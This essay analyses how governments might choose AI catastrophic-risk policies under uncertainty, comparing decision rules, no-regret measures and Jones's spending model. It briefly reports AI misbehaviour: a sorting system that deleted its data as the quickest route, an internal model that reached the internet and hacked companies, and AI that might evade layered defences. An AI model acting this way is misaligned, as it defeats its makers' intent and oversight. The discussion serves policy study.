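If maximin is applied only to outcomes, it leads to the strange conclusion that the government should do nothing. The worst outcome under every policy is a catastrophe that costs the country $646 trillion. The cheap policy adds $1 billion to that loss and the strict one adds $500 billion, so inaction has the least bad worst case. Phillips-Robins makes a similar complaint about pandemics, where no available policy removes the worst case and the rule gives officials no guidance.

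A more useful version, close to one that philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed, applies maximin to expected losses. For each policy, the official calculates the expected loss at every probability in her set and takes the largest. She then chooses the policy for which that figure is smallest. In the example, every policy's expected loss is largest at 5%, and the strict policy has the smallest loss at that probability, so she chooses it.

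Tokson recommends maximin for AI. He argues that when a new technology brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure, policymakers should choose the approach with the best worst case. In his view, adopting a rule that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to quantify. Since most rules reduce the danger without eliminating it, his argument needs the version of maximin based on expected losses. If stricter laws that removed more of the risk were available, that version would favor them over the modest laws he calls a step in the right direction.

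Tokson also relies on estimates. To show that the risk is not trivial, he cites the expert surveys and argues that people can estimate the chance of extinction in stages, by looking at precedents for each stage. One precedent for an AI system acting against its makers' wishes is a system trained to sort data quickly, which found that deleting the data was quickest. If such estimates are good enough to show that the danger deserves a response, it is unclear why officials should ignore them when deciding how strong the response should be.

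Gardiner's version has the same difficulty, because he would apply maximin only to realistic threats. That limit stops people from blocking anything they like by imagining a disaster, but somebody has to decide how improbable a threat must be before officials can ignore it. Phillips-Robins suggests that a 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He argues that an official who can draw those lines already has probabilities and could use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance cannot rest on probabilistic risk assessment alone, but its threshold is only that the uncertainty be "sufficiently non-trivial" to justify continued study. A low threshold is easier to defend when crossing it leads to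 research instead of a ban.

Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. Maximin would reject the drug, which is plainly wrong. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure Knightian uncertainty, because it depends on knowing that the bad outcome is improbable. He accepts that the objection can work when people know that every probability in the range is small, but people disagree about whether that is true of catastrophic AI risk.

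### Minimax regret

A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy the government could have chosen had it known the true risk. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

A government that chooses the strict policy wastes $500 billion if the risk turns out to be 1 in a million, while one that chooses the cheap policy misses a gain of about $5.6 trillion if the risk turns out to be 5%. The second mistake is more than eleven times as large, so the strict policy is the choice under minimax regret. This result rules out inaction, as supporters of cheap policies would hope, but it doesn't justify stopping at the cheap policy.

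Minimax regret also doesn't show that the strict policy is strict enough, because its result depends on which options are considered. If the options include a drastic policy that costs $10 trillion and removes 90% of the risk, the strict policy's largest regret rises to about $13 trillion, because the drastic policy would have done that much better at a risk of 5%. The drastic policy's largest regret is about $10 trillion, so minimax regret now selects it.

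The choice that minimizes the largest regret depends even more on which risks are listed. Without the 5% row, the largest regret in the original example is about $1 billion for the cheap policy, $5.5 billion for inaction and $500 billion for the strict policy, so the cheap policy is chosen. The choice changes to the strict policy when the highest risk on the list exceeds about 0.8%.

Climate researchers have tried the rule on a much larger scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised average welfare, with all models weighted equally, took nearly thirty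 years longer to do so.

The reason is an asymmetry like the one in the AI example. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was fifteen times as large. The worst cases came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, so a panel that left those models out could have recommended cutting emissions much more slowly.

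Some of the thirty-year gap, however, must come from how Rennels and colleagues measured losses or which policies they compared, rather than from caution about the worst case. They also looked for the policy with the smallest average regret, and it too ended emissions in 2050. With equal weights, minimising average regret should select the same policy as maximising average welfare, provided both calculations use the same units and list of policies.

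Rennels and colleagues could take their climate policy models from published research on temperatures, economic growth and the cost of cutting emissions. For AI policy, there are mainly people's opinions about the final probability, and even a large number of opinions can't substitute for a set of models.

### Ambiguity aversion

Most people dislike unknown probabilities, even when the stakes are small. Suppose you win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball from an urn of 250 blue and green balls. Many people would prefer an urn that they know holds 125 of each colour to one with an unknown mixture, and they would still prefer it if green were the winning colour. No single probability explains both preferences, because the chances of drawing blue and green from the unknown urn would both have to be below one half.

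This is ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found the behaviour deliberate and orderly. People who show it act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst.

An official can apply this to the three policies by starting from her best estimate and moving part of the way towards the worst probability in her set. Suppose her best estimate is 0.1% and the worst probability is 5%. If she moves 5% of the way, she acts as if the risk were about 0.35%, and the cheap policy is best. If she moves 10% of the way, she acts as if it were 0.59%, and the strict policy is best. The strict policy becomes the better choice when she moves just over 6% of the way. Ambiguity aversion is less extreme than maximin, but the official has to choose how cautious to be, and in this example a small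 difference in caution decides whether the government spends $1 billion or $500 billion.

The fact that people behave this way does not show that they are right to. Rennels and colleagues note that economists who study climate policy still disagree about whether governments should share this attitude.

### Precautions can be dangerous too

The precautions considered so far cost only money. Sunstein warns that eliminating a worst case can also create new risks and give up very large benefits, which he calls potential "miracles". Phillips-Robins makes the same point about AI, which might design cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity. If a ban prevents that destruction by giving up the cures, the precautionary principle forbids the ban as well as the technology, because the ban has a terrible worst case of its own, such as a pandemic that an AI-designed vaccine would have stopped.

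Even a small side effect could cancel a policy's advantage over inaction. If the AI risk is 5%, the strict policy lowers it by one percentage point, but it would lose its whole advantage if it also raised the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 0.92 points. At a risk of 0.1%, the cheap policy would lose its advantage if it raised the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe by about 1 in 118,000, perhaps because a reporting duty discouraged work on vaccines. Nobody has shown that it would, and disclosure rules seem much less likely than a halt to have such an effect.

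Precautions also compete for money. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic and may have a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it could spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the other hazards, even those that are very likely to happen.

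Sunstein proposes judging maximin by a rough cost-benefit test that needs no probabilities, rather than concluding that it is irrational. The test considers how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which would be foolish because a country can easily bear a $10 million loss. By the same test, the cheap AI policy is easy to accept, since its largest loss is about $1 billion. The strict policy is a much harder case because it could cost about $1,500 per American and achieve almost nothing.

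Sunstein ends by supporting strong protective measures where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible example. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That view is easy to accept when the precautions cost $1 billion, but it needs more argument than he gives when they cost $500 billion. He describes his concluding paragraphs as a mildly desperate request for help from decision theorists.

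### Who chooses the set?

Only one of these rules works without any candidate probabilities, and in the example it recommends doing nothing.

| Rule | What officials must supply | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | Candidate probabilities and a weight for each | Cheap if the average is between 0.015% and 0.41%, strict if it is higher |
| Maximin over outcomes | A list of possible outcomes | None |
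| Maximin over expected losses | A set of probabilities | Strict |
| Minimax regret | A set of probabilities and a list of policies | Strict |
| Ambiguity aversion | A set, a best estimate and a degree of caution | Cheap or strict |

The two rules that select the strict policy depend mostly on the highest estimates in the set, so whoever decides which high estimates to include has a great deal of power. One of the researchers quoted earlier put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%. An official who averages the estimates can give that figure very little weight. Under minimax regret she can only include it or leave it out, and if she includes it, it counts as much as an estimate from a forecaster with a long record. This gives campaigners a reason to push for including high estimates and developers a reason to push for excluding them.

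Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed scoring each probability function for reliability and using only those that score well enough. This is sensible, but someone has to assign the scores and choose the cut-off, which takes much the same judgement as choosing Bayesian weights. Officials who use imprecise probabilities can admit that they do not know the risk, but they still have to decide whose estimates to trust.

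Agency staff would probably draw up the set of probabilities, perhaps with an outside panel, and legislators or courts could challenge it. The staff could publish the points at which the decision changes. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate is equivalent to about 0.4% a decade and their upper quartile to about 1.6%. The minimax regret rule doesn't determine how high the set should go, but a government using it would choose the cheap policy if the set stopped at the median and the strict one if it included the upper quartile.

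The choice between the cheap policy and no policy is much less sensitive. With only those two options, minimax regret selects the cheap policy whenever the set contains a risk above about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200. Even the superforecasters' median, about 0.05% a decade, exceeds that threshold. To reject the cheap policy under this rule, a critic would have to argue that 0.05% is too high to belong in the set, or that the policy would remove less than 1% of the risk.

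## Which policies are worth having whatever the size of the risk?

Most rules for deciding under deep uncertainty require officials to choose whose estimates of the risk to use. Officials don't have to make that choice for a policy that would be worth its cost even if AI could never cause a catastrophe. Several writers have listed policies meant to be safe choices in this sense, but they use two different standards.

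A no-regret policy has benefits that exceed its costs even if the catastrophic risk is negligible. A low-regret policy loses little if the risk is negligible and gains much if the risk is large. (Neither standard is the same as minimax regret, which can select a very expensive policy.)

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on one of two programmes. The first repairs hospital software and prevents $1.2 billion of ordinary cybercrime. The second runs an office that collects incident reports and prevents $200 million of ordinary accidents. If AI cannot cause a catastrophe, the hospital programme still has a net benefit of $200 million, while the reporting office has a net loss of $800 million. With the cautious inputs used earlier, the office repays its cost only if it also lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least about 1.2 in a million.

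Even someone who thinks an AI takeover is a fantasy should already support the hospital programme, so if the government hasn't funded it, the reason is something other than disagreement about AI. A list of no-regret policies therefore cannot show that catastrophic risk justifies government action, and that claim can be tested only by looking at policies like the reporting office.

Catastrophic risk can still affect how much to spend on a no-regret programme. Once the worst faults are fixed, a second $1 billion for hospital software might prevent only $600 million of cybercrime. Spending it would then be justified only if it had other benefits, such as reducing a small chance of catastrophe.

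### Many defences instead of one

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies must turn new models into products and then reorganise their work around them. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. Astronomers settled a similar question about an asteroid that they had given about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032.

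This view creates a dilemma for policymakers who aren't sure it is right. To contain a superintelligent system, a government would want a few closely watched developers. To guard against monopoly and ordinary misuse, it would want powerful AI to be widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, so they look for measures that people on both sides can accept. They divide their resilience programme into four groups:

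- Broad social protection includes support for a free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork for later defences includes research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers, and more technical expertise in government.
- Measures that help however AI develops include early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.
- Measures that help only if AI is a normal technology include promoting competition and the release of open models. These could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

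They describe the first three groups as "no regret". The second and third groups include most of the low-cost AI policies that people worried about extinction ask for, so two of the best-known critics of extinction forecasts support those policies too.

Narayanan and Kapoor define no-regret policies as ones that will help regardless of the future of AI, which doesn't require their benefits to exceed their costs. A reporting law could help a little in every possible future and still cost more than it is worth. They don't estimate what the policies cost. They could do so despite their objection to extinction probabilities, because a no-regret claim depends only on ordinary harms that leave records, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

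The fourth group of policies does not meet their own standard of preferring policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once others have downloaded it. If the catastrophic risk over the decade is 5% and open releases raise it to 5.05%, the expected loss is about $323 billion.

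One reason to have many defences is that the others still work when one fails. As an invented example, suppose a single control stops 90% of attacks, while four weaker defences each stop half of whatever reaches them. Together the four let through about 6% of attacks, slightly less than the single control's 10%. If the single control fails, every attack gets through, but if one of the four fails, only 12.5% do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of computer worms in the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws.

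This calculation assumes that the four defences fail independently. But an AI system that can get around one of them might get around them all, as people who fear superintelligence expect. Resilience therefore protects better against criminals using AI than against an AI system that outwits everyone.

### Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI, but asks, "But what if it's wrong?" He accepts that the economy looks normal so far. When he wrote, American unemployment was still below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

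The opposing case Thompson sets out depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a better model, which then builds a better one still. He contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. If it does, new capabilities could strain the economy, the law and systems of government, and the first country to achieve it might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

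Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a 2026 sequel, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They quote a later passage in which Thompson says he can understand a plan to treat AI as an "abnormal" technology, one that compels the government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They infer that he supports such a plan, since he concludes that AI is abnormal, and complain that he doesn't specify the restrictions.

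In their sequel, they argue that a restriction is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be. California's SB 53 is partly precautionary, but the legislature debated and passed it, and it leaves developers free to release their models. An emergency order against open models would have all three features.

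Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controlling access to AI would be burdensome and ineffective. Countries could partly control nuclear weapons because these require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict what researchers publish, and keep extending the controls as the technology advanced. In the 1990s, the American government restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

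Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience also comes from computer security. Automated tools have been finding software flaws faster than any human for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall that during the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and they concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

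They disagree with Thompson about how much time defenders will have. Hospitals and power companies can repair their systems before attackers exploit the flaws if AI capabilities improve slowly, but not if a large jump comes every few weeks. The case for no-regret measures doesn't depend on who is right, and Thompson could support them too, but the disagreement does affect whether those measures are enough.

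### The 23 recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with 23 "low-regret" recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published on August 6. The same seven authors also wrote a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, as a guest post for the blog Noahpinion.

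Fist and colleagues think the evidence for rapid automation is fairly good and the evidence about its dangers much weaker. They don't recommend slowing AI down now. They want the government to be able to respond well later, and fear that an unprepared one would resort to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. They set five criteria. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
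- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits", even if the risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

Because the third criterion contains an "or", two kinds of policy can qualify for the list. A policy is no-regret if it has clear benefits that exceed its costs. A policy with low costs but no benefits besides reducing catastrophic risk is at most low-regret, since it is justified only if there is some chance of catastrophe.

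The recommendations cover seven areas: transparency, government capacity, risk management, technology for verifying agreements, resilience to attacks, competition with China, and diplomacy. Their costs vary so much that each recommendation has to be judged separately. The four measures below are tested against the three levels of risk from the previous section, here called negligible (1 in a million over the decade), moderate (0.1%) and large (5%).

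**A pathogen early-warning system.** Fist and colleagues want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on adding genetic sequencing to its existing surveillance of travellers, wastewater and clinics. On the earlier figures for COVID-19, pandemics that severe cost the United States an average of $160 billion a year. The system would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 0.05%, or about $8 billion per pandemic. If a pandemic's damage were spread evenly over two years, ending it nine hours sooner would be enough. Officials would have to act on the warning, but the threshold is still very low, and the calculation assumes no risk from AI. The system would be more valuable if AI helped people create pathogens, although Fist and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, researchers had not measured a significant benefit to novices.

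**A larger government testing centre.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, evaluates AI models for the federal government. Fist and colleagues would give it at least $84 million a year, or $840 million over a decade, based on an earlier proposal for 184 staff. To repay that through catastrophic risk alone, CAISI would have to lower the risk by 1.3 in a million. It could also help other agencies deal with ordinary cyberattacks and financial fraud. If AI-assisted cybercrime cost the country $10 billion a year (an invented figure), preventing just under 1% of it would repay CAISI's budget whatever the size of the catastrophic risk. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it. Fist and colleagues also call $84 million a minimum and expect that managing fully automated research would take much more, so this budget would cover only the preparation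 for it.

**Technology for verifying agreements.** Two countries that distrust each other might agree to limit dangerous AI research if each could check how the other was using its AI chips without seeing its secrets. The methods under study include chips that report what code they are running, spot checks on computations, and power meters used to estimate a data centre's activity. None is mature, and even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on them. Proposals for developing them include prizes, a demonstration data centre, and test equipment that might cost tens of millions of dollars.

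Suppose the whole programme costs $500 million, the technology has a 20% chance of being ready in time, countries then have a 5% chance of signing an agreement they would otherwise have rejected, and the agreement removes 10% of the risk. Multiplying these invented percentages gives an efficacy of 0.1%, which is worth about $650,000 if the risk is negligible, $650 million if it is moderate, and $32 billion if it is large. After subtracting its cost, the programme loses almost the full $500 million, or roughly $1.50 per American, if the risk is negligible, but gains about $150 million if the risk is moderate and $31.5 billion if it is large.

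This is a low-regret policy, since little except the danger from AI could justify it. The actual gain would probably vary even more, because countries are more likely to sign an agreement if the danger looks serious. But the calculation should also subtract the cost of stopping whatever the agreement stops. Verification technology only makes an agreement possible, and the agreement itself might cost as much as a halt.

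**Tighter controls on chips.** Fist and colleagues want Congress to stop more chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China. They estimate that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that this lead could grow to more than two years if the government also prevented the theft and copying of models and made data centres easier to build. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that if the danger is remote, the controls needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Its claim in February that AI progress had plateaued now looks wrong, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a large jump in cyber capabilities within months, but suppliers would lose those sales however fast AI progresses.

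If American and allied companies lost $5 billion a year in profit (again invented), the controls would cost $50 billion over the decade. To justify that cost, they would have to remove 7.7% of a moderate risk. A longer lead reduces the risk only if companies or the government use the extra time for safety, and it could increase the risk if China responded by taking more chances. The controls also fit the first two criteria badly, because they block harmless uses of the chips in China, such as running a hospital's software. They may be no-regret for someone who values an American lead for military reasons, but not even low-regret for someone who values trade.

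The table shows what share of the risk each measure must remove to repay its cost. It counts ordinary benefits only for the early-warning system.

| Measure | Cost over ten years | If the risk is negligible | Efficacy needed, moderate risk | Efficacy needed, large risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen early warning | $800 million | Natural pandemics alone probably justify it | None | None |
| CAISI | $840 million | Depends on its ordinary benefits | 0.13% | 0.003% |
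| Verification technology | $500 million (invented) | Loses nearly all its cost | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| Chip controls | $50 billion (invented) | Depends on the value of a lead over China | 7.7% | 0.15% |

### Worth having, but is it enough?

A policy can easily pass either standard and still leave most of the risk in place. If all 23 recommendations were adopted and each removed 1% of the remaining risk, together they would remove about 21% of the original risk. A 5% risk would fall to about 4%, which nobody who believed the 5% estimate would find acceptable.

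In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly criticizes a bill that would let anyone publish any open model. He thinks such a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks, however strictly it regulates the largest companies' closed models. He is right that a dangerous capability could spread through the exempted models. But such a bill could still reduce the risk, for example if the most capable models are closed and an accident is most likely to start with one of them.

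Cheap measures can also be too weak or too unclear to do even their limited job. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. If they are right, two of the main American reporting laws would not have covered one of the most alarming AI incidents so far. In Europe, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty could keep regulators from getting the information they need. Better drafting could fix both problems at little extra cost.

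An official who believes the risk is large should therefore ask for more than low-regret policies. She should still support them, unless adopting them makes stronger measures less likely.

### Do cheap measures crowd out stronger ones?

In the previous section's example, the cheap policy was worth $322 billion and the strict policy $5,960 billion at a 5% risk. At that risk, passing the cheap policy does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of getting the strict one by more than about 5.4 percentage points. If the risk is only 0.1%, the strict policy costs $371 billion more than it is worth, so blocking it is an added benefit of the cheap policy. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether it is bad for the cheap policy to crowd out the strict one.

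There is little evidence so far that passing a weak law leads legislators to believe they have dealt with AI. Illinois enacted compulsory audits after California and New York had passed lighter laws without them. The federal government changed course even faster, according to Lawfare. In early June 2026, the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model for fear of cyberattacks. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The voluntary process did not stop officials from acting drastically when they were alarmed, although one episode cannot show how often that would happen.

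The same episode supports the argument that low-cost measures help governments prepare for later decisions. A government that reverses itself twice in a month probably lacks people who can tell it how dangerous a model is, and Lawfare urges it to hire technical staff before the next such case. Better testing would also help officials learn how large the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor think neglecting low-cost measures makes drastic ones more likely. When they wrote their sequel, they had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both sides of the debate favour all three. They attribute this to procedure and the number of people who can block a decision, which slow the federal government and make unilateral action by the president look attractive. If they are right, it would be welcome for low-cost measures to crowd out some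 drastic ones. Fist and colleagues suggest that if the country's software had been more secure at the start of 2026, the government might not have restricted Anthropic's models.

Legislators can also link a low-cost measure to a stronger one in advance. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write guidelines that specify which levels of capability are dangerous and what companies should do when they reach them, such as moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety work. But the guidelines would not be binding, and a government could do nothing even if it saw that a threshold had been crossed. A law could make the response automatic, for instance by requiring audits once developers had reported a certain number of serious incidents. That might make the law harder to pass, and California's legislators removed the scheduled audits from SB 53 before approving it.

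## What if nobody knows whether the policy works?

Many of the calculations so far assumed that a cheap policy removes 1% of the risk, but that figure is a guess. If the true share is 0.001%, a policy that looked like a bargain is a waste of money. If the policy makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, it would be a bad idea even if it were free.

### Jones's model of safety spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. People in his model give up some consumption for a period of about ten years. At the end of it, either everybody dies or the danger has passed for good. Jones looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. At that level:

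safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones finds it plausible that this is at least 0.01%, and he takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. The value of life is $10 million for an average American's remaining years, or roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person, which is about $56,000. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so spending almost 2% of national income seems justified even with these low figures.

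For the full model Jones needs to know how the risk falls as spending grows. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) removes half of the other half, a second year's GDP removes half of what is then left, and so on:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ

where n is the number of years of GDP spent. On these assumptions Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

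Efficacy matters as much as the risk in this model, because the solution depends on the risk and the share of it that money can remove only through their product. Halving either one lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%. If a year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best level is 7.2%.

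Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%. Spending a year's GDP eliminated between 0% and 99% of that removable risk. He varied the value of life and the length of the period as well. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

Spending nothing is best when the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. Jones tests this by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (one-half), the length of the period in years (10), and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP (60%). The product is 3, and a society should spend nothing only if it is below 1. It would fall below 1 if spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumed, or if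 the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The 33.1% depends on the ranges he chose. When the removable share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, it is below 1% in only one run in a hundred. Policies that hardly work are therefore rare in the simulations, yet one of the main disagreements about a reporting law is whether it would have much effect.

### Years and decades

Spending 15.8% of GDP looks too high on Jones's own figures. With GDP of about $85,000 per person, it comes to roughly $13,400 a year, or $134,000 per person over ten years. Yet Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, and this spending removes only a third of it.

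The likely cause is a mismatch between yearly and ten-year units. In a footnote, Jones treats one year's GDP as a tenth of the income available during the period, so 15.8% of that income is about 1.6 years of GDP. But he measures the value of life in years of consumption. By the end of the period, that value is about 120 years instead of 180, because people have ten fewer years to live and Jones discounts the future a little. Removing 0.33 percentage points of risk is then worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years of consumption. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal, so people in it pay about 1.6 years of income for a risk reduction worth about 0.4 years.

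The 15.8% cannot refer to a single year's spending either, because that much money would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, while Jones's table of results gives two-thirds.

If both sides of the calculation are in ten-year units, the first dollar of safety spending returns about 42 cents. The best amount to spend in the baseline is then zero, and stays zero unless the risk exceeds about 2.4%. If the simulations were rerun in matching units, the best amount would be zero in roughly 85% of runs.

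Jones had not corrected this by August 2025, when his slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference used the same baseline and the same test for spending nothing. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York came close to the problem as a discussant. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he put two question marks beside the rough estimate of about $1,000 per person, just above the model's much larger result, but he didn't mention the units. Chevalier (2025) doesn't mention them either in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment that calls Jones's core message seemingly "incontrovertible". The abstract of Jones's published chapter still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year, and Jones gave the same results as before in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, but neither answers the objection.

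Much of the argument still holds. In the model, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the baseline risk by ten, so someone who puts the risk at 5% should still want to spend 8.3% of GDP a year, and someone who puts it at 10% should want to spend 15.8%. Jones also gave some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, which raised his baseline result to 29.5%. With the units corrected, that version still supports spending about 5%. But on his baseline assumptions, a 1% risk does not justify enormous spending for people who care only about themselves.

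According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss from a computer security breach on preventing it. The same limit applies to Jones's curve. If the risk is 1% and money can remove half of it, the removable loss is worth about 0.6 years of consumption. The limit is 37% of that, which is 0.22 years, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years. Spending more can't be justified, however well the money works. Even 2.2% is justified only if spending a year's GDP would remove about 99% of the removable risk.

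### What the first billion buys

Cheap policies raise a different problem, because Jones chose his curve to describe spending on the scale of a whole economy, and American GDP is about $31 trillion. On the baseline curve, spending $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk. With the cautious inputs and a 1% risk, a $1 billion policy must remove 0.015% of the risk to break even, more than ten times as much.

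Under Jones's rough estimate, in which a 1% increase in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01%, doubling a $1 billion budget removes about 0.7% of the risk. That is more than 600 times as much as the curve implies. Both are assumptions from the same paper, and Jones calls neither a measurement.

The main question is whether governments can find a few unusually effective things to do first. On the curve, the first billion dollars are hardly more effective than the hundredth billion. That would be strange if safety spending is like most other spending, where people fix the cheap and obvious faults first. But if nobody knows which faults matter, the first billion may go to the wrong ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (3 ooms is a factor of 1,000) asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys and noted that many people in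 the field accuse each other of making the risk worse.

### Covid-19 and asteroids

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by restricting their own economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones argues that similar spending could make sense.

Paying at the same rate to avoid a 1% risk of death would cost about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year if spread over ten years. Jones acknowledges that nobody has shown the 4% was the right amount. People might have been willing to pay much more. In an earlier model by Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow, people would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of the population.

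The larger difference is that during Covid-19 people had some idea what they were getting for the money. Lashkari points out that the deaths from Covid-19 and the costs of avoiding them were well defined. Whatever else was uncertain, people who stayed at home met fewer infected people. Nobody can say with similar confidence how a billion dollars of AI safety research would change the chance of extinction.

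Chevalier adds that most of the benefit of staying at home went to the person who did it, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But protection against extinction benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so she prefers a comparison with asteroids. She roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to cut 1.2 in 100,000 from the chance that an asteroid would wipe out its population within ten years. With 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,100 deaths on average, at around $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses.

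That comparison shows what a government was willing to pay, but the government might have accepted a higher price, and perhaps should have paid far more. Chevalier's example also shows what good evidence of efficacy looks like. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and measured the change in its path. A government can't test a reporting law this way, because there is no harmless superintelligent system to try it on.

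### When the regulator doesn't know how well safety research works

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of losing control of AI never exceeds a ceiling and, to keep a rival from overtaking, that no stage of development arrives more than a year late.

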